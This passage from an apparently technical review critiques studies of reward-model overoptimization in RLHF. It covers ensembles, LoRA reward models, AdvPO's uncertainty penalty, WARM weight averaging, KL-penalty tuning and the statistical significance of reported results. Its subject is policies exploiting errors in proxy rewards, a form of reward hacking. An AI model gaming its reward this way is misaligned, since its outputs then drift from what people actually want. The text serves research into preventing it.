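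The paper's other six experiments use no ensemble. A language model such as Gemini or DeepSeek gives a range of plausible scores, the training reward is a random draw from that range, and the midpoint serves as the true reward. Any systematic mistake in the language model's scores therefore counts as correct, so these experiments can measure sensitivity to noise but can't detect overoptimization. The KL divergence was again similar because both methods adjusted β during training to hold it near a target of 0.7.

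The statistical significance of some of these six results is also doubtful. In one, 41% of variance-aware policies were worse than the reference, against 48% with ordinary PPO, and the reported p-value is 0.028. In two others, the figures were 24% and 29%, with reported p-values of about 0.04. With 80 policies for each method, a standard test of two proportions gives p-values of about 0.19 and 0.24. The remaining results, including the one with the ensemble, are still significant under the same test.

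### Baselines that differ in more than the ensemble

Zhai and colleagues report that their method beat ordinary RLHF by a large margin on both summarization and question answering. They don't state the KL penalty weight β for the baseline, or the weights on the KL and uncertainty penalties for their own method. Even with those numbers, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because the two methods also used different reward models.

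The baseline's reward model was a single model with all its weights fine-tuned. The new method used five LoRA adapters. On question answering, where the reward models were built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, held-out accuracy was as follows:

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, fully fine-tuned | 68.5% |
| Five LoRA adapters | 71.0% |
| Five LoRA adapters trained to differ | 72.0% |

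A gain of 3.5 points is large, about what Duan and colleagues got in their test from ten times as much data. The table has no entry for a single LoRA adapter, so the gain could come from combining five models or from LoRA itself, which changes fewer weights and may overfit less. Either way, the policy may have improved because its reward model was more accurate, not because of the uncertainty penalty. This explanation is much weaker for summarization, where accuracy differed by only 0.3 points.

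The KL penalty also took a different form. Let L be the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) for a sampled response. In ordinary RLHF, β·L comes off the reward. Zhai and colleagues instead add β₁·L² to the loss that they minimise directly. To compare the two, write ∇log π for the change in the policy's weights that makes a response more likely. Then

gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of L · ∇log π

gradient of L², for a fixed sample = 2L · ∇log π.

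On average, the squared term pulls the policy back twice as strongly as an ordinary KL penalty with the same coefficient β. If the team used the same β for both methods, the natural baseline would be an ordinary KL run with β doubled.

Two results in the paper are less exposed to these problems. The team trained policies on the mean score of the same kind of LoRA ensemble, with and without the uncertainty penalty, and averaged the results over four seeds. Only the policies trained without it overoptimized significantly. Because the reward models were the same, this comparison isolates the uncertainty penalty, although a larger β might have had a similar effect. On summarization, the team's method also reached a higher gold reward than RLHF at a lower KL divergence. If the KL penalty works like early stopping, the baseline's β would have little effect on that comparison.

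The gold model used as the judge on question answering is a further concern. It had 3 billion parameters, fewer than the 7-billion-parameter reward models it was used to check. Zhai and colleagues chose it because it was trained on more data, but that data included the collection used to train their reward models, so it may share some of those models' errors.

### AdvPO and the reference responses

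AdvPO makes it possible to see how much a single change to the baseline can matter. The method begins with the observation that a reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and that its scoring layer then takes a weighted sum of them. Zhang, Ton and colleagues treat the embedding as reliable and the weights as uncertain, since the weights depend closely on the limited preference data. A response is uncertain if its embedding points in a direction that the training responses rarely took. With e for the embedding, the measure is

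U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = c·I + the sum of e·eᵀ over the training responses.

Here b sets the width of the confidence range, I is the identity matrix, and c is a small constant that keeps M invertible. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and length 1, 99 training responses lie along the first axis and one along the second, and c = 1. M then has 100 and 2 on its diagonal. A new response along the first axis has U = 0.1·b, and one along the second has U = 0.71·b, about seven times as much. The calculation adds very little compute to one pass through the reward model, but it has the same limitation as heads on a shared encoder.

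A cautious rule would subtract U from each response's score. AdvPO is milder. It imagines an adversary who chooses one set of scoring weights for all of the policy's responses together, within the confidence range, so as to reduce the policy's average lead over a set of reference responses. These are acceptable answers written by people or by the policy before this training. If g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses, the adversary can reduce the lead by

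b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g).

This penalty is zero when the policy's responses match the reference responses on average, and it generally grows as the policy moves away, much as the KL penalty does. AdvPO therefore restrains the policy with two penalties, one more than the PPO baseline. In the team's synthetic experiment, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, PPO overoptimized on both datasets, while AdvPO stayed at a small KL divergence with a high gold reward. A larger KL coefficient β would also have kept PPO at a small KL divergence, but the main text gives no value for β and reports no sweep, so it doesn't show whether PPO would then have reached the same gold reward.

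In the team's second experiment, which used human preference data, GPT-4 and human labellers compared finished policies in pairs. The next table gives AdvPO's net lead over each baseline, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. HH is Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an assistant.

| Baseline | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 11 | 57 |
| PPO with reference responses | 10.5 | 16 |
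| AdvPO without reference responses | 6 | 57 |
| PPO with a penalty of U on each response | 11.5 | 37 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 12.5 | 57 |
| Ensemble of five LoRA adapters | 46.5 | 68 |

On TL;DR, the lead over PPO falls from 57 points to 16 when PPO also receives the reference responses. In theory the references should make no difference to PPO, because subtracting their score shifts the reward of every response to a prompt equally, which leaves π* unchanged. If they helped PPO so much, the plain PPO baseline must have been far from the best policy for its own objective. Better tuning might have closed some of that gap without any estimate of uncertainty.

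On TL;DR, AdvPO without reference responses and plain PPO both trailed the full method by 57 points. Scores against a common opponent are only a rough guide, but the uncertainty estimate seems to have added little without the reference responses. On HH the reference responses mattered less, and AdvPO kept nearly all of its lead over PPO when PPO had them too.

The 16-point lead is also uncertain. The TL;DR percentages are all whole numbers and the HH percentages are multiples of 0.5, which would fit 100 comparisons for TL;DR and 200 for HH. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the lead would be about 10 points.

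Against AdvPO, the ensemble of three models did about as badly as plain PPO on both datasets, and the LoRA ensemble did much worse. The team implemented the LoRA ensemble in two ways and reported the better one. The comparison favours plain PPO in one respect, because its single reward model had 7 billion parameters and the ensemble's members had 3 billion each. These results agree with the earlier finding that a larger single model often beats several small ones.

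These ensembles were baselines for another method, so their variance weights need a sweep too. An ensemble with a badly chosen variance weight can lose to plain PPO, just as a single model with a badly chosen β can lose to an ensemble. The result is a reason to doubt that small ensembles beat a larger reward model, but it doesn't show that the larger model is better.

The synthetic experiment gives some independent support for that doubt. On TL;DR, disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models did not rise steadily as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened, but U did. Using five models instead of three didn't fix this. A later version of the paper is titled *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*.

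### Runs that continue past the peak

Ahmed and colleagues ran PPO for 15 passes over the training prompts to test overoptimization thoroughly, which also gave the policy trained on a single reward model more time to get worse. Their hyperparameter tables don't list a KL coefficient, so the strength of the KL penalty during those passes is unknown.

The paper doesn't make clear what the coefficient would apply to. Its printed objective includes β times a KL divergence between π and π_old. In PPO, π_old normally means the policy just before the current update, so the penalty would limit only the size of each update. But the text describes a constraint towards the original policy, which would be the ordinary penalty. If the runs limited only the update size, the experiment resembles the β = 0 case of Coste and colleagues, where cautious ensembles also did best.

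The plots show gold reward against KL divergence, averaged over three seeds, and the single model's curve rises and then falls. Comparing the peaks would be more informative than comparing the ends of the curves. The paper's most important claim, however, is that three heads on one shared encoder do about as well as three separate reward models. This comparison is between two ensembles, so it does not depend on the single model's β.

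Ramé and colleagues also trained their summarization policies past the peak, for about 8,000 steps. Averaging the weights of more reward models raised the reward from an independent evaluator and delayed its collapse. A developer who can stop early gains little from the delay but does benefit from the higher peak.

"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" reports as its main result that a policy trained with weight averaging won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model, according to an automatic judge it calls an oracle. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a gap of about 1.35 points, roughly twice the largest gap that Eisenstein and colleagues found with tuned penalties, although the judges and reward models were different. The gap could arise because weight averaging produced a much better reward model, or because the policy trained with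 a single reward model had passed its peak. The win rate alone can't distinguish these explanations or show how each method would do at its own best penalty.

The amount of reward-model training differs too. Averaging the weights of ten models takes ten fine-tuning runs with different learning rates and dropout settings, as in a hyperparameter search. The matching baseline would be the best of ten single models, but the single-model curves in the paper's main plot of the collapse are individual fine-tuning runs. The plot also includes an ordinary ensemble that averages scores, but it has only two members, while the weight averages have two, six and ten. Only the two-member curves compare weight averaging with score averaging at equal reward-model training.

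### The scale of the evidence

Among the studies in the table, the largest reward models compared with a baseline whose β was swept are the 3-billion-parameter models of Eisenstein and colleagues. The comparisons with 7-billion-parameter reward models and policies, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues; Zhai and colleagues; and Zhang, Ton and colleagues, either use a fixed β or have no stated value for it.

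Researchers at large companies did some of this work. Ramé and colleagues, who were at Google DeepMind, argue that ordinary ensembles fit badly with the trend towards larger reward models, and Zhang, Ton and colleagues make the same objection. Such papers show that company staff tested the methods, but they are much weaker evidence of use in released models than a technical report describing how a company trained one.

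Scale could change the comparison in either direction. In the sweep by Eisenstein and colleagues, the pretrain ensemble's lead after tuning grew with reward model size on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness. Larger single models resist overoptimization better, which leaves less for an ensemble to correct. Zhang, Ton and colleagues leave models of around 70 billion parameters to future work. At 7 billion parameters, testing five values of β for a single model and an ensemble, with three seeds each, would take 30 PPO runs.
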